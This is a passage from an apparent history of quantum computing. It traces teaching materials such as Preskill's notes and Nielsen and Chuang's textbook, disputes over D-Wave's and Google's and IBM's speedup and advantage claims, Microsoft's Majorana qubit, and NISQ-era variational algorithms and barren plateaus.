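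Summer schools gave people more time together. A session at Benasque, in the Spanish Pyrenees, ran from 5 to 25 July 1998, and many participants stayed for all three weeks. The participant list includes the ion-trap physicists Cirac and Blatt; Carlton Caves, who was about to challenge the magnetic resonance experiments; and Harry Buhrman, a computer scientist from Amsterdam. Les Houches, a long-established physics school in the French Alps, devoted a session to entanglement and quantum information processing in 2003 and published the lectures as a book.

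### The quant-ph archive

Physicists had posted papers on arXiv, a free online archive, since 1991, but its quantum physics section, quant-ph, did not open until December 1994. Shor's preprint had circulated by e-mail in the spring of that year. Alexei Kitaev, then at the Landau Institute in Russia, heard about the result but could not get the paper, so he worked out his own proof. He posted his method, which was more general than Shor's, on arXiv in 1995.

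Preskill knew little about Kitaev until he asked colleagues whom to invite to Caltech and heard that Richard Jozsa had met an amazing young Russian at a conference in Japan. Preskill found Kitaev's paper on arXiv, read it and arranged a visit in 1997. The following year they taught a course together. Getting Shor's preprint had depended on knowing the right people. Once papers were on quant-ph, computer scientists could read new physics without subscribing to physics journals, and students could read papers from both fields.

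Steane posted a review in 1997 that covered information theory, computer science and quantum physics together. The standard textbook came out three years later.

### Preskill's lecture notes

Preskill began teaching quantum computation at Caltech in 1997. According to his *Course Information for Physics 219/Computer Science 219 Quantum Computation*, he wrote the first six chapters of his notes, totaling 321 pages, that academic year and added a chapter on error correction in 1999. He put the notes on the web. The preface to the National Science Foundation's report on its 1999 workshop directed readers to three websites about the field, including Preskill's course page.

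He hoped to teach physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and engineers together. He told them that a previous course in quantum mechanics would be useful but might not be essential. He also recommended some knowledge of information theory, coding theory and complexity theory, and promised to review all three.

Preskill opens the first chapter, *Introduction and Overview*, by explaining why a physicist would teach a course about information. Information is always stored in some physical system, so physics limits what anyone can do with it. Erasing a bit, for instance, necessarily produces a little heat. He then introduces qubits in the |0⟩ and |1⟩ notation that physicists already used for quantum states, followed by the circuit model. One of his first examples is a problem from Deutsch.

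A black box takes 24 hours to compute a function f, which turns one bit into another. The user wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are the same. An ordinary computer has to run the box twice, which takes 48 hours, but a quantum computer needs only one run:

1. Put the input qubit in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and a second qubit in the superposition |0⟩ − |1⟩.
2. Run the box, which flips the second qubit whenever f is 1. Flipping |0⟩ − |1⟩ only reverses its sign, so the effect is to reverse the sign of the part of the input for which f is 1.
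3. Apply a Hadamard gate to the input qubit and measure it. Matching signs give 0, and opposite signs give 1.

| f(0) | f(1) | Sign on input 0 | Sign on input 1 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | + | + | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | − | − | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | + | − | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | − | + | 1 |

A student can check every row by hand without knowing what the qubits are made of. The example is small, but it contains the superposition, single function call and interference that Simon's and Shor's algorithms also use.

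Preskill's notes originally covered quantum states, measurement and entanglement first, then information theory, and then computing. He later moved circuits and algorithms ahead of information theory. He has kept revising the notes, most recently the error-correction chapter in March 2026. He has never released a typeset version of the planned chapter on fault tolerance, so students have had to use handwritten notes for part of that material.

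### Nielsen and Chuang's textbook

Cambridge University Press published *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, by Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang, in 2000. Chuang had worked on the magnetic resonance experiments. Unlike Preskill, he and Nielsen covered computing before most of the information theory.

| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Fundamental concepts | Overview, quantum mechanics, computer science |
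| Quantum computation | Circuits, the Fourier transform, search, physical hardware |
| Quantum information | Noise, distance measures, error correction, entropy, information theory |

The book's second chapter teaches quantum mechanics and the third teaches computer science, so most readers could skim one and study the other. Appendices cover background in probability, group theory and number theory, along with RSA. Lov Grover remembered a postdoc who called the book "too elementary" because it didn't assume that readers knew quantum mechanics, though that made it more useful to computer scientists.

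Each chapter ends with a short history and suggestions for further reading, which lead from the exercises to research papers. In one of the publisher's *Endorsements*, Bennett wrote that a student working alone could read the book for a year and "emerge ready to tackle the current literature". Endorsements tend to be generous, but such a route had hardly existed before. The main earlier textbook he mentioned, by Jozef Gruska in 1999, took a computer science perspective.

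The book became the standard reference. Inventaire's online catalogue entry, *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, reports more than 39,000 Google Scholar citations as of January 2020. In an undated blog post, Nielsen found it among Google Scholar's ten most cited physics books, though he warned that the service missed some citations and counted others twice. Citations also measure use by researchers better than use in classrooms. Preskill recommended the book alongside his own notes on the 2005–06 page for his course, *Ph219/CS219 Quantum Computation* (2005), and Lancaster University's *PHYS483* lists both the book and the notes as further reading.

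### Why the subject could have a textbook

Nielsen and Chuang wrote their textbook at a good time. Theorists had agreed on the circuit model in 1993, and by 1997 they had proved most of the theorems a first course needs, including the limit on how fast a quantum computer can search and the threshold theorem. A textbook written in 1994 would have been too early to cover quantum error correction.

Robert Solovay and Kitaev proved that a short sequence of gates from almost any complete set can closely approximate any gate from another set. The number of gates needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the precision, so making the approximation a thousand times more accurate takes relatively few extra gates. Teachers could therefore use whichever gates made the explanation simplest, and students could still apply the results to other machines.

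Students could also check their answers to the exercises. They could multiply out the gates of a circuit they had designed, or test an error-correcting code they had proposed by working through the possible errors one by one. In 2000, whether a particular laboratory device would scale to a thousand qubits was a much more important question, but a textbook could not set it as an exercise because nobody knew the answer.

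The textbook does not seem to have started the field's growth. *Quantum technology 2.0* (2021), an analysis of 54,598 papers that also covers quantum sensing and communication, found that annual output doubled about every two years until 1999, after which the doubling time rose to four years and later to seven. This does not show that the book had no effect, because fields usually grow fastest in percentage terms when they are small. The book probably did more to change who could enter the field than to speed up its growth.

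There is some evidence that researchers in different specialities drew on the same literature. In *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research*, Ichikawa (2022) linked papers that cited the same earlier works. The most recent papers formed a dense network of 14 large communities, on subjects ranging from making qubits to studying algorithms. Some of that density may come from papers citing the same few standard works. *The Landscape of Academic Literature in Quantum Technologies* (2019) found that most papers, apart from certain key ones, were cited mainly within their own communities. A common vocabulary let theorists read ion-trap papers, but most researchers still specialised.

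### The missing engineering

Only one of the textbook's twelve chapters is about building a quantum computer. The chapters on noise present a general mathematical description of errors, which a theorist can use for any device. They do not cover how to make a chip, design its microwave controls, cool it or find out why one of its qubits keeps failing.

It would have been hard to do much better in 2000, because nobody knew which hardware to teach. Preskill recalls that superconducting devices, which IBM and Google later adopted, were "really lousy" then, with short coherence times. The chapters on circuits are still useful, but detailed engineering chapters would have dated quickly.

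In 2009, Waterloo's quantum institute started a two-week summer school for undergraduates. *USEQIP* (Donohue, Laforest and colleagues, 2026) describes the school after 17 years. The school introduces students from around the world to the field's experimental tools, and a linked programme offers summer internships. Many former students have since contributed to quantum research, but the school attracts people who are already interested in the field, so their later success does not show how much the school helped them.

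Other teaching materials reached people without graduate training in the subject. Aaronson published notes for undergraduates, *Lecture notes! Intro to Quantum Information Science*, and remarked that there were already dozens of books on the subject. *Quantum Computing for Programmers, 2nd Edition* (Hundt, 2025) explains more than 50 techniques and algorithms with Python and C++ code that readers can run on a simulator. It teaches programmers to write quantum algorithms but not to maintain the hardware.

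### Theorists and engineers

Attendance at QIP gives a rough idea of how many people work on the theory. CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, says that before about 1999 the work was concentrated in Montreal, Oxford, Bristol, IBM and AT&T. DePaul University (1998) expected about 100 people at the second QIP meeting, an invitation-only event in Chicago in January 1999. ERCIM reported that the 2001 meeting in Amsterdam drew 150 people from 24 countries. Recent conferences before the January 2026 meeting in Riga drew nearly 1,000 people each, and QIP said about a third of attendees were early-career researchers.

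The number of theorists worldwide must be larger than the attendance, since many students and researchers do not attend in any given year. Some participants work for technology companies, so attendance does not measure the number of university posts.

Engineers are harder to count because they have no equivalent meeting and often come from other fields, but demand for them has grown. In 2021 Preskill estimated that there were more than 100 quantum startups, some building hardware and others selling services, in addition to the large technology companies. He also faced far more competition in hiring postdocs than in the early 2000s.

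A company that builds quantum computers also needs people who design amplifiers, write control software and maintain vacuum systems. Many of them can train in ordinary engineering departments, so a count of quantum information graduates would exclude them. Counting everyone at quantum companies would include them, but also sales staff.

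## D-Wave and the claims of quantum supremacy

Quantum companies were making large public claims well before they had useful products. On 13 February 2007 D-Wave, a company near Vancouver, demonstrated what it called the first commercial quantum computer at the Computer History Museum in California. A remotely controlled 16-qubit chip in Canada searched a database for similar molecules, planned the seating for a wedding and solved a Sudoku. An ordinary laptop could have done all three, and D-Wave offered no evidence that its chip was faster or that its computations relied on quantum effects. Nobody was close to the error-corrected logical qubit that ARDA's roadmap had set as a goal for that year, but D-Wave could offer 16 qubits because it was building a different kind of machine.

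### Quantum annealing

A D-Wave machine searches for the lowest-energy setting of a group of two-valued variables, rather than running a sequence of gates. The user gives each connected pair of variables a penalty for agreeing or for differing, and the energy is the total penalty. If every pair among three variables is penalized for agreeing, at least one penalty is unavoidable, because two of the three must share a value. With hundreds of variables, such conflicts make the best setting very hard to find. Many scheduling and design problems take this form.

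Simulated annealing, a common classical method, flips variables at random. It often accepts changes for the worse at first, but less often as the program lowers a simulated temperature. It may have to climb over a barrier of bad settings to get from a good one to a better one.

Quantum annealing is a looser version of Farhi's adiabatic method. The machine gradually weakens a field that holds the qubits in an equal superposition while it strengthens the penalties. A quantum system can also tunnel through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Tunneling helps most when the barrier is tall but narrow, so that only a few variables have to change together.

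Users run D-Wave's chips many times and keep the best result, because the chips do not run slowly enough or in enough isolation to guarantee the best answer, as the ideal adiabatic method would. The chips also cannot run Shor's algorithm. In 2011 D-Wave was selling a 128-qubit machine, while the largest ion-trap experiments had 14 qubits, but these counts are a poor guide to which machine was more powerful.

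Lockheed Martin bought that 128-qubit machine, reportedly for about $10 million, and installed it at the University of Southern California (USC). In 2013 Google, NASA and a university research association acquired a 512-qubit successor. These sales also let academics test the machines.

### Defining a speedup

In 2013 Catherine McGeoch, a consultant to D-Wave, and Cong Wang found that a D-Wave machine was about 3,600 times faster than a commercial optimisation program on one type of problem. But the program was a general-purpose one that also had to prove its answer was the best. Classical programs written for D-Wave's type of problem soon matched the machine's speed.

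To prevent such mismatches, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, distinguished five claims that people had all been describing as "speedup".

| Kind of speedup | The quantum device beats |
|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible classical algorithm, by mathematical proof |
| Strong | The best classical algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it |
| Plain "quantum speedup" | The best classical algorithm available |
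| Potential | One classical algorithm, or a chosen set |
| Limited | Classical algorithms that use the same approach as the device |

Rønnow and colleagues measured speedup as the classical time divided by the quantum time, and looked at how this ratio changed as problems grew. Two mistakes can make the ratio falsely appear to grow. The first is to use the same long run time for every problem. Small problems then take longer than they need to, so larger ones seem to take little extra time. The second is to ignore that larger problems use more of D-Wave's chip, while an ordinary processor stays the same size. To avoid counting the benefit of extra hardware as a quantum speedup, the team divided the ratio by the number of variables.

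They tested up to 503 qubits on problems with random penalties, running each problem at least 1,000 times. They used the success rate to calculate how many runs would give a 99 per cent chance of finding the best answer. A 10 per cent success rate, for example, means 44 runs. They found no evidence of a quantum speedup across the whole data set, and inconclusive results on parts of it. As the problems got larger, the solution time grew in broadly the same way for D-Wave's machine and for two classical simulations of annealing.

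Random problems may have been a poor test for quantum speedup, since their energy barriers are low and tunnelling helps little. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, built problems whose difficulty they could adjust. They found no speedup on the hardest problems, but could not rule one out on some of the easier ones.

### Google's factor of 100 million

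Google then designed a problem to suit the machine. *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (Denchev, Boixo and colleagues, 2015) linked many pairs of eight-qubit groups. In each pair, one group settles early in the wrong direction, and all eight of its qubits have to flip to correct it. The quantum machine can tunnel to the right setting, whereas simulated annealing has to flip the variables one at a time while the penalty rises.

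On a typical problem with 945 variables, simulated annealing needed about a billion restarts, or roughly 110 days on one processor core. D-Wave's machine needed about a twentieth of a second, making it 180 million times faster.

News headlines often shortened this to a quantum computer 100 million times faster than an ordinary one, but the researchers had written that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup", because other classical programs solved most problems that fit this chip's layout much faster than D-Wave's machine. They had designed the test problem to make simulated annealing fail, and had run simulated annealing on a single core. A second classical method, which imitates tunnelling, was also up to 100 million times slower than D-Wave's machine, but the gap did not grow noticeably with the size of the problem.

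Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, concluded that Google's advantage held only over sequential classical methods such as simulated annealing. In the 2014 terminology, this was a limited speedup. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) reports firmer evidence of a limited speedup on a newer D-Wave machine, this time with properly chosen run times. A classical simulation of quantum annealing still outperformed the machine.

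The intelligence agencies tried to improve the hardware. In 2017 IARPA, the successor to ARDA, chose USC to lead a five-year project worth up to $45 million, according to Blumenthal's *USC to Lead IARPA Quantum Computing Project*. The project aimed to build annealers that had only 100 qubits but much longer coherence, and that ran at least 10,000 times faster than the best classical computers. NASA Ames and Texas A&M were to do the testing, and researchers from both had helped write the 2016 critique of Google's result. This was a sensible arrangement, but nobody has publicly shown an annealer that meets the project's goal.

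D-Wave later turned from optimisation to physics, which suits its machines better because the chip is a kind of programmable magnet. In March 2025 its researchers reported in *Science* that they had simulated the rapid evolution of magnetic materials. They estimated that the hardest cases would take Frontier, one of the fastest supercomputers, nearly a million years.

Two groups challenged the claim almost immediately. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, in Lausanne, simulated some of the systems in three days on four graphics processors. Researchers at the Flatiron Institute and New York University simulated others with tensor networks, which break a large calculation into many small linked tables. D-Wave replied that neither group had covered all its shapes, sizes and measurements. That was true, but classical computers could clearly do some of what D-Wave had described as beyond them.

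### Sampling as a test

In 2012 Preskill proposed the term "quantum supremacy" for a quantum device doing what no ordinary computer can. Many researchers now prefer "quantum advantage". Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, sets three conditions for it: the device must be programmed for a task specified in advance, its lead must widen as problems grow, and no existing classical machine must be capable of the task.

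Factoring large numbers would demonstrate quantum supremacy, but it needs far better machines. Theorists therefore looked for the easiest quantum task that would still be hard for a classical computer, even if it was useless. In 2011 Aaronson and Alex Arkhipov proposed boson sampling, which sends identical photons through a network of partly reflecting mirrors and records where they come out. The probability of each result depends on a sum over all the ways the photons could have got there, and nobody knows a fast way to calculate it. A group at USTC claimed a quantum advantage with this method in 2020. According to Hangleiter, classical computers have since reproduced every boson-sampling experiment except one from 2025.

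Random-circuit sampling uses an ordinary programmable quantum computer. The experimenter runs randomly chosen gates and measures all n qubits, which gives a string of n bits. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. The usual score is

2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the observed strings) − 1

Uniformly random strings score 0. A perfect machine scores 1 because its strings have, on average, twice the ideal probability of uniformly random ones. The score is hardest to check for the circuits of most interest to a supremacy claim, because calculating the ideal probabilities requires simulating the circuit on a classical computer.

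### Ten thousand years

Google published the first claim of quantum supremacy in October 2019. Its Sycamore chip ran 20 layers of two-qubit gates on 53 qubits and produced a million samples in 200 seconds, a task that Google estimated would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years. The readout of each qubit was wrong about 4 per cent of the time, so all 53 would be right only about once in nine runs. With gate errors included, Preskill puts the proportion of correct outputs at one in 500, which was enough to give a clear statistical signal over millions of runs.

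Two days before the paper came out, IBM, which had built that supercomputer, replied that 2.5 days would be enough. Storing all 2⁵³ amplitudes takes about 72 petabytes, too much for the machine's working memory, so Google had assumed a slower method. IBM proposed using the disks as well. IBM never ran the calculation, but others found better methods and ran them. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline in classical computing time.

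| Source | Classical time for Google's task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 10,000 years | Estimate for one algorithm |
| IBM, 2019 | 2.5 days | Estimate |
| Tensor-network groups, from 2021 | Days, then hours, then minutes | Calculations on GPUs and supercomputers |
| Later GPU calculation | Less than the experiment's 200 seconds | Calculation with better samples than the chip's |

The classical programs had to match only the low score that Sycamore's errors produced, so they could skip most of the calculation. Google was probably right that nobody could match the chip in 200 seconds in 2019. But if IBM's figure was correct, Google had overestimated the chip's advantage by a factor of more than a million.

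Google's estimate of the score for its hardest circuits is one part of the claim that has held up well. The team could not calculate that score, so it extrapolated from smaller and simpler circuits. Researchers later used simulations to calculate the score directly, and the results agreed with the extrapolation.

Larger experiments followed at USTC, Google and Quantinuum, with up to 98 qubits. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports a 61-qubit run that would take Frontier an estimated 110 years. Such estimates assume the best methods known at the time. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), a sceptical review, points out that better methods can later change the verdict on an experiment.

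### Whether anyone has shown an advantage

Hangleiter thinks experimenters have shown a quantum advantage, and was surprised to find in an informal poll that fewer than half of his colleagues agreed. Many had stopped following the subject after classical computers simulated the 2019 experiment. As of his 2026 article, he knew of no other random-circuit experiment that anyone had simulated, though USTC's 56-qubit one looked feasible to simulate. He compares the evidence to tests of Bell's theorem in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists but left loopholes.

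Hagar, a historian and philosopher of science, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The NISQ Trap* (2026). He finds that every flagship claim but one failed within eighteen months, because someone reproduced it classically, it turned out to rest on easy structure, or a theorem covered it. He attributes this pattern to noisy machines being able to run only short or highly structured circuits, which classical algorithms handle well.

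Hagar and Hangleiter disagree partly about what counts as a refutation. Hagar considers Google's 2024 random-circuit result on its Willow chip refuted by a theorem, while accepting that nobody has reproduced its samples. Such theorems typically assume that the error rate per gate stays fixed as circuits grow. Hangleiter replies that experimenters have cut their error rates fast enough to keep scores at around 0.1 per cent even with more qubits. A theorem about ever larger circuits also doesn't provide a program for simulating a particular chip, so Hangleiter seems to have the better argument about the existing experiments. Both agree that noisy machines can't maintain such scores indefinitely as they gain qubits unless they use error correction.

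Hagar's exception is Quantum Echoes, which Google published in October 2025. The chip runs a circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. Another quantum computer could check the resulting number. Google reported that the 65-qubit experiment took 2.1 hours and would take the Frontier supercomputer 13,000 times as long. Hagar notes that the team checked its results against exact calculations only up to 40 qubits, and that the signal needed a roughly twenty-fold correction for noise. One approximate classical method would take minutes to hours per circuit, but nobody can confirm its accuracy at 65 qubits. The claim still stands, though the factor of 13,000 depends on ruling that method out.

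In November 2026 Google researchers reported winning a two-player game 98.30 per cent of the time on a quantum processor, against a classical limit of 88.89 per cent, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). That kind of limit applies to classical players who cannot communicate, so exceeding it demonstrates quantum correlations more than computing power.

### IBM's 70 logical qubits

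On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes and was beyond the practical reach of classical computers. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era." The same day, IBM made two other claims of quantum advantage, both about simulating physical systems, in *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*.

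The Chicago experiment addressed the checking problem. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) start with Clifford gates, which are easy to simulate, so that they can measure how accurately the chip runs the circuit. They then add non-Clifford T gates, which make simulation hard, but only where these gates cannot affect the error checks. They show that adding the T gates reduces accuracy only slightly. This guarantees a minimum fidelity for a circuit that they cannot simulate.

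The term "logical qubits" somewhat overstated the protection against errors. The first version used 70 data qubits and 27 check qubits, and the checks could detect errors but not correct them. The team threw away every run in which a check found an error. In the revised experiment, it kept only about one run in 2,600.

Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) responded with a classical simulation in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They noticed that the qubits sat in a line with two open ends, and worked along the line instead of forward in time. This made the largest table in the calculation 256 times smaller than IBM had estimated. The number of T gates did not affect how much computation was needed. On 256 GPUs, they calculated the probabilities of all 2,051 published outputs in 37.3 minutes, and the results were consistent with IBM's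 fidelity figure.

IBM's team then joined the ends of the line into a ring of 64 qubits, and made the three critics co-authors of the revised paper. Qiu and colleagues simulated that version in November on only eight GPUs:

| | IBM's chip | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| Guaranteed fidelity | At least 0.349 | At least 0.908 |

Qiu and colleagues traced the weakness to the checks. Good checks leave few places for T gates except near the end of the circuit, where the gates make simulation only slightly harder. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Within a week of Qiu and colleagues' submission, IBM's team posted a new circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. Qiu and colleagues' methods could not simulate the new circuit, but its guaranteed fidelity fell to 0.162. Nobody had simulated it when Qiu and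 colleagues wrote their paper.

All of this happened on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public website where IBM's team had posted its circuits and samples, so outsiders could attack the exact problem IBM had chosen and IBM could repair it.

### Microsoft and the Majorana qubit

Critics of Microsoft had a harder time. The company was developing a qubit that would store information in a pair of Majorana zero modes, states that should, in theory, appear at the two ends of a superconducting wire. Local noise should hardly disturb information spread across both ends, so a computer made of such qubits might need far less error correction.

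In 2018 a group in Delft led by Leo Kouwenhoven, by then a Microsoft employee, reported strong evidence for these states in *Nature*. The wire's electrical conductance levelled off at exactly the predicted value. Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, former colleagues of Kouwenhoven, later obtained more of the data and found that the paper had left out measurements that did not fit. The group retracted the paper in March 2021, citing insufficient scientific rigour. Independent experts found no fabrication and thought the researchers had been caught up in the excitement.

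In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1, which it said contained eight topological qubits. The accompanying *Nature* paper described a way to read out such a qubit, and the journal's editors noted that the results were not evidence that the devices contained Majorana modes. Henry Legg, a physicist at St Andrews, argued that Microsoft's test for these modes could give different answers for the same device depending on the range of data analysed. Microsoft rejected his criticism and presented new measurements in March, but many physicists found them too noisy to settle the matter.

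The 2018 Majorana paper took three years to overturn, compared with a few weeks for IBM's first circuit. An outsider with enough GPUs can test a sampling claim, but testing a Majorana claim requires the company's raw data or a laboratory that can make the same delicate devices.

### Claims and money

Large claims have continued to attract money despite the public corrections. D-Wave had revenue of about $9 million in 2024, and in mid-2025 it raised $400 million by selling new shares. Its claim in *Science* presumably helped, but shares in other quantum companies had also risen sharply. In February 2025 DARPA moved Microsoft to the final stage of a programme to design a useful quantum computer. The agency's reviewers could see confidential data, so they may have had good reasons that outsiders cannot judge.

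Corrections also spread more slowly than announcements. On 3 December 2026, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) still presented IBM's original 70-qubit result as beyond classical computers and dated it to the autumn, although Manabe and colleagues had simulated it classically in August.

Hagar thinks the confusion has been "productive of funding", and worries that the US government will repeat it. The Department of Energy wants a fault-tolerant quantum computer by 2028, with 150 to 250 logical qubits and an error rate of 10⁻⁸. By qubit count alone, IBM's 70 would be nearly halfway to 150, but the effective error rate of its two-qubit gates was about 2 × 10⁻⁴, some 20,000 times the target.

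## Near-term machines and the NISQ programme

Most of the machines behind these claims ran without error correction. John Preskill named such machines NISQ, for "noisy intermediate-scale quantum", in a talk at a business conference on 5 December 2017. "Noisy" meant that errors would go uncorrected, and "intermediate-scale" meant 50 to a few hundred qubits, roughly the point at which ordinary computers can no longer simulate a machine by brute force.

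Preskill's term "NISQ" changed how researchers saw their field's position. A 50-qubit machine without error correction fell short of the goal that ARDA's roadmap had set for 2012, but researchers could now see it as part of an era with its own research programme.

The written version, *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* (Preskill, 2018), was partly a message to investors, who had arrived sooner and more suddenly than most academics expected. Preskill was confident that physicists would learn from the machines, especially about how systems of many entangled particles change over time, but he did not know whether businesses would find a use for them. He thought it was worth trying because programmers have often found methods that work long before anyone could explain why, as with deep learning, and people experimenting on real quantum computers might do the same.

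He also warned that NISQ machines would not change the world by themselves, and that the field "must not lose sight of the essential longer-term goal" of fault tolerance. A less noticed warning was that making a circuit more resistant to noise might also make it easier to simulate on an ordinary computer.

### How noise limits a circuit

If each gate fails with probability p, a circuit of G gates runs without any error with probability (1 − p)^G.

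| Gates | 1 error in 100 | 1 error in 1,000 | 1 error in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 37% |

The best two-qubit gates of 2018 failed slightly more than once in 1,000 times. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, a circuit with 693 gates is more likely than not to contain an error, so Preskill put the practical limit at about 1,000 gates. On 100 qubits, one layer can hold 50 two-qubit gates, so a circuit with full layers reaches that limit after 20 layers.

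Some errors are harmless, and averaging over many runs can recover a weak signal. But as in the magnetic resonance experiments, the number of runs needed grows with the square of the loss in signal. If the failed runs average to zero, a circuit of 10,000 gates needs about 500 million times as many runs as it would without errors.

### The variational loop

A thousand gates are far too few for Shor's algorithm, so theorists designed methods that leave most of the work to an ordinary computer. Alberto Peruzzo and colleagues introduced the variational quantum eigensolver (VQE) in *A variational eigenvalue solver on a quantum processor* (2013). VQE looks for the lowest energy of a molecule or another quantum system. No state can have an average energy below that level, so a trial state with a lower energy than the last one is a better guess.

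1. The quantum device runs a short circuit with adjustable angles, which prepares a trial state.
2. It measures the qubits, and repeats the preparation and measurement until the averages give a good estimate of the energy.
3. An optimiser on an ordinary computer uses the estimate to choose new angles.
4. The loop continues until the energy stops falling.

A toy version needs one qubit and one angle. A reading of 0 counts as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1, and the energy is the average direct reading plus the average reading after a Hadamard gate.

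| Angle | Direct reading | After a Hadamard gate | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| 270° | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The optimiser would settle at 225°, which gives the system's lowest possible energy. Even here the device needs two sets of runs, because no single run can give both readings.

The quantum approximate optimisation algorithm (QAOA) applies a similar loop to ordinary optimisation problems. Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann introduced it in *A Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2014). One of their problems, MaxCut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The circuit starts with an equal superposition of all the divisions. One operation rotates the phase of each division in proportion to the number of links it cuts, and another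 mixes divisions that differ in the placement of a single point, so that interference can raise the probability of measuring a division that cuts many links. The optimiser chooses the angle for each operation.

For networks where every point has three links, Farhi and colleagues proved that one round of the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA) always reaches at least 0.6924 of the best possible cut. But Michel Goemans and David Williamson had published a classical algorithm in 1995 that averages at least 0.878 on any network. In *Quantum Supremacy through the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm*, Farhi and Harrow (2016) acknowledged that classical guarantees were better for some problems, but argued that QAOA might still be valuable because its output is hard to simulate. More rounds give better answers but need more gates.

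### The cost of measuring

The energy of a molecule is a sum of many terms, and the device has to measure them all precisely. In *Towards Practical Quantum Variational Algorithms* (2015), Dave Wecker, Matthew Hastings and Matthias Troyer estimated that optimising the circuit for a small molecule could require about 10¹⁹ samples. Collecting them at one per microsecond would take about 300,000 years. They concluded that the method was impractical in that form.

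Researchers have since found ways to measure several terms at once. *Measurements as a roadblock to near-term practical quantum advantage in chemistry* (2020) reports that even with one common method of grouping terms, the number of measurements grows at least as fast as the fifth power of the problem's size, so doubling the size requires at least 32 times as many.

### Barren plateaus

An optimiser also has to work out which way to turn the angles, usually by estimating the gradient, which is how quickly the energy changes as each angle changes. *Barren plateaus in quantum neural network training landscapes* (McClean, Boixo and colleagues, 2018) showed that for a wide class of random circuits the gradient averages zero and its variance shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, so in large circuits the gradient is almost always close to zero. The team, all at Google, saw the same decline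 in simulations of up to 24 qubits. They called these flat regions barren plateaus.

For a simple measurement on n qubits, the variance of the gradient is proportional to 1/2ⁿ, so distinguishing a typical gradient from zero takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs. With 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ runs. At 2,000 runs a second, it would take about 18,000 years to determine whether to increase or decrease a single angle.

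Ordinary neural networks had a vanishing-gradient problem too, and researchers overcame it. McClean and colleagues explained why the quantum version is worse. In an ordinary network the gradient can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, but the computer can still easily calculate it to many digits, whereas a quantum device has to estimate it from random measurement results.

Random circuits are only one cause of barren plateaus. *Effect of barren plateaus on gradient-free optimization* (2020) lists others, including noise and any goal that depends on comparing the state of all the qubits at once. Optimisers that don't use gradients have the same problem, because the energy hardly varies from one setting to the next. The review *Research progress on quantum neural networks and quantum machine learning* (May 2026) still treats barren plateaus as a major obstacle.

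### Trainable circuits and classical simulation

Theorists responded by designing circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023), in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, asked whether the properties that prevent barren plateaus also make the quantum computer unnecessary.

The simplest case is a shallow circuit on a line of qubits, followed by a measurement of one qubit. Each layer of gates lets only a few more neighbours affect that qubit. After five layers, at most ten qubits can affect the result, even if the machine has 1,000. An ordinary computer can ignore the other 990 and track 1,024 amplitudes. The gradient also stays large enough to measure because the result depends on so few qubits.

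Cerezo and colleagues examined 11 types of circuit and starting condition that avoid barren plateaus, and found a comparable shortcut for every one. In each case, the relevant part of the calculation fitted into a space that grows only polynomially with the number of qubits. Some cases still require a quantum computer to collect data about the starting state once, after which an ordinary computer runs the whole optimisation.

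They did not prove that this must always happen, and they built a contrived counterexample. Cleverly chosen starting angles might also land in a steep part of a mostly flat landscape, and a polynomial-time simulation can still be too slow to use. These are reasonable grounds for more research but a much weaker basis for a business plan, because anyone proposing a variational circuit now has to explain why it is both trainable and hard to simulate.

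### IBM's "utility" experiment

In June 2023 an IBM-led team made the best experimental case for noisy machines up to then. In *Evidence for the utility of quantum computing before fault tolerance*, Kim, Eddins and colleagues (2023) used a 127-qubit chip to simulate a magnet whose atoms were laid out like the chip's qubits. Each time step rotated every qubit by a chosen angle and then made neighbouring qubits interact. The longest runs had 20 steps, with 60 layers and 2,880 controlled-NOT gates, well above Preskill's ceiling.

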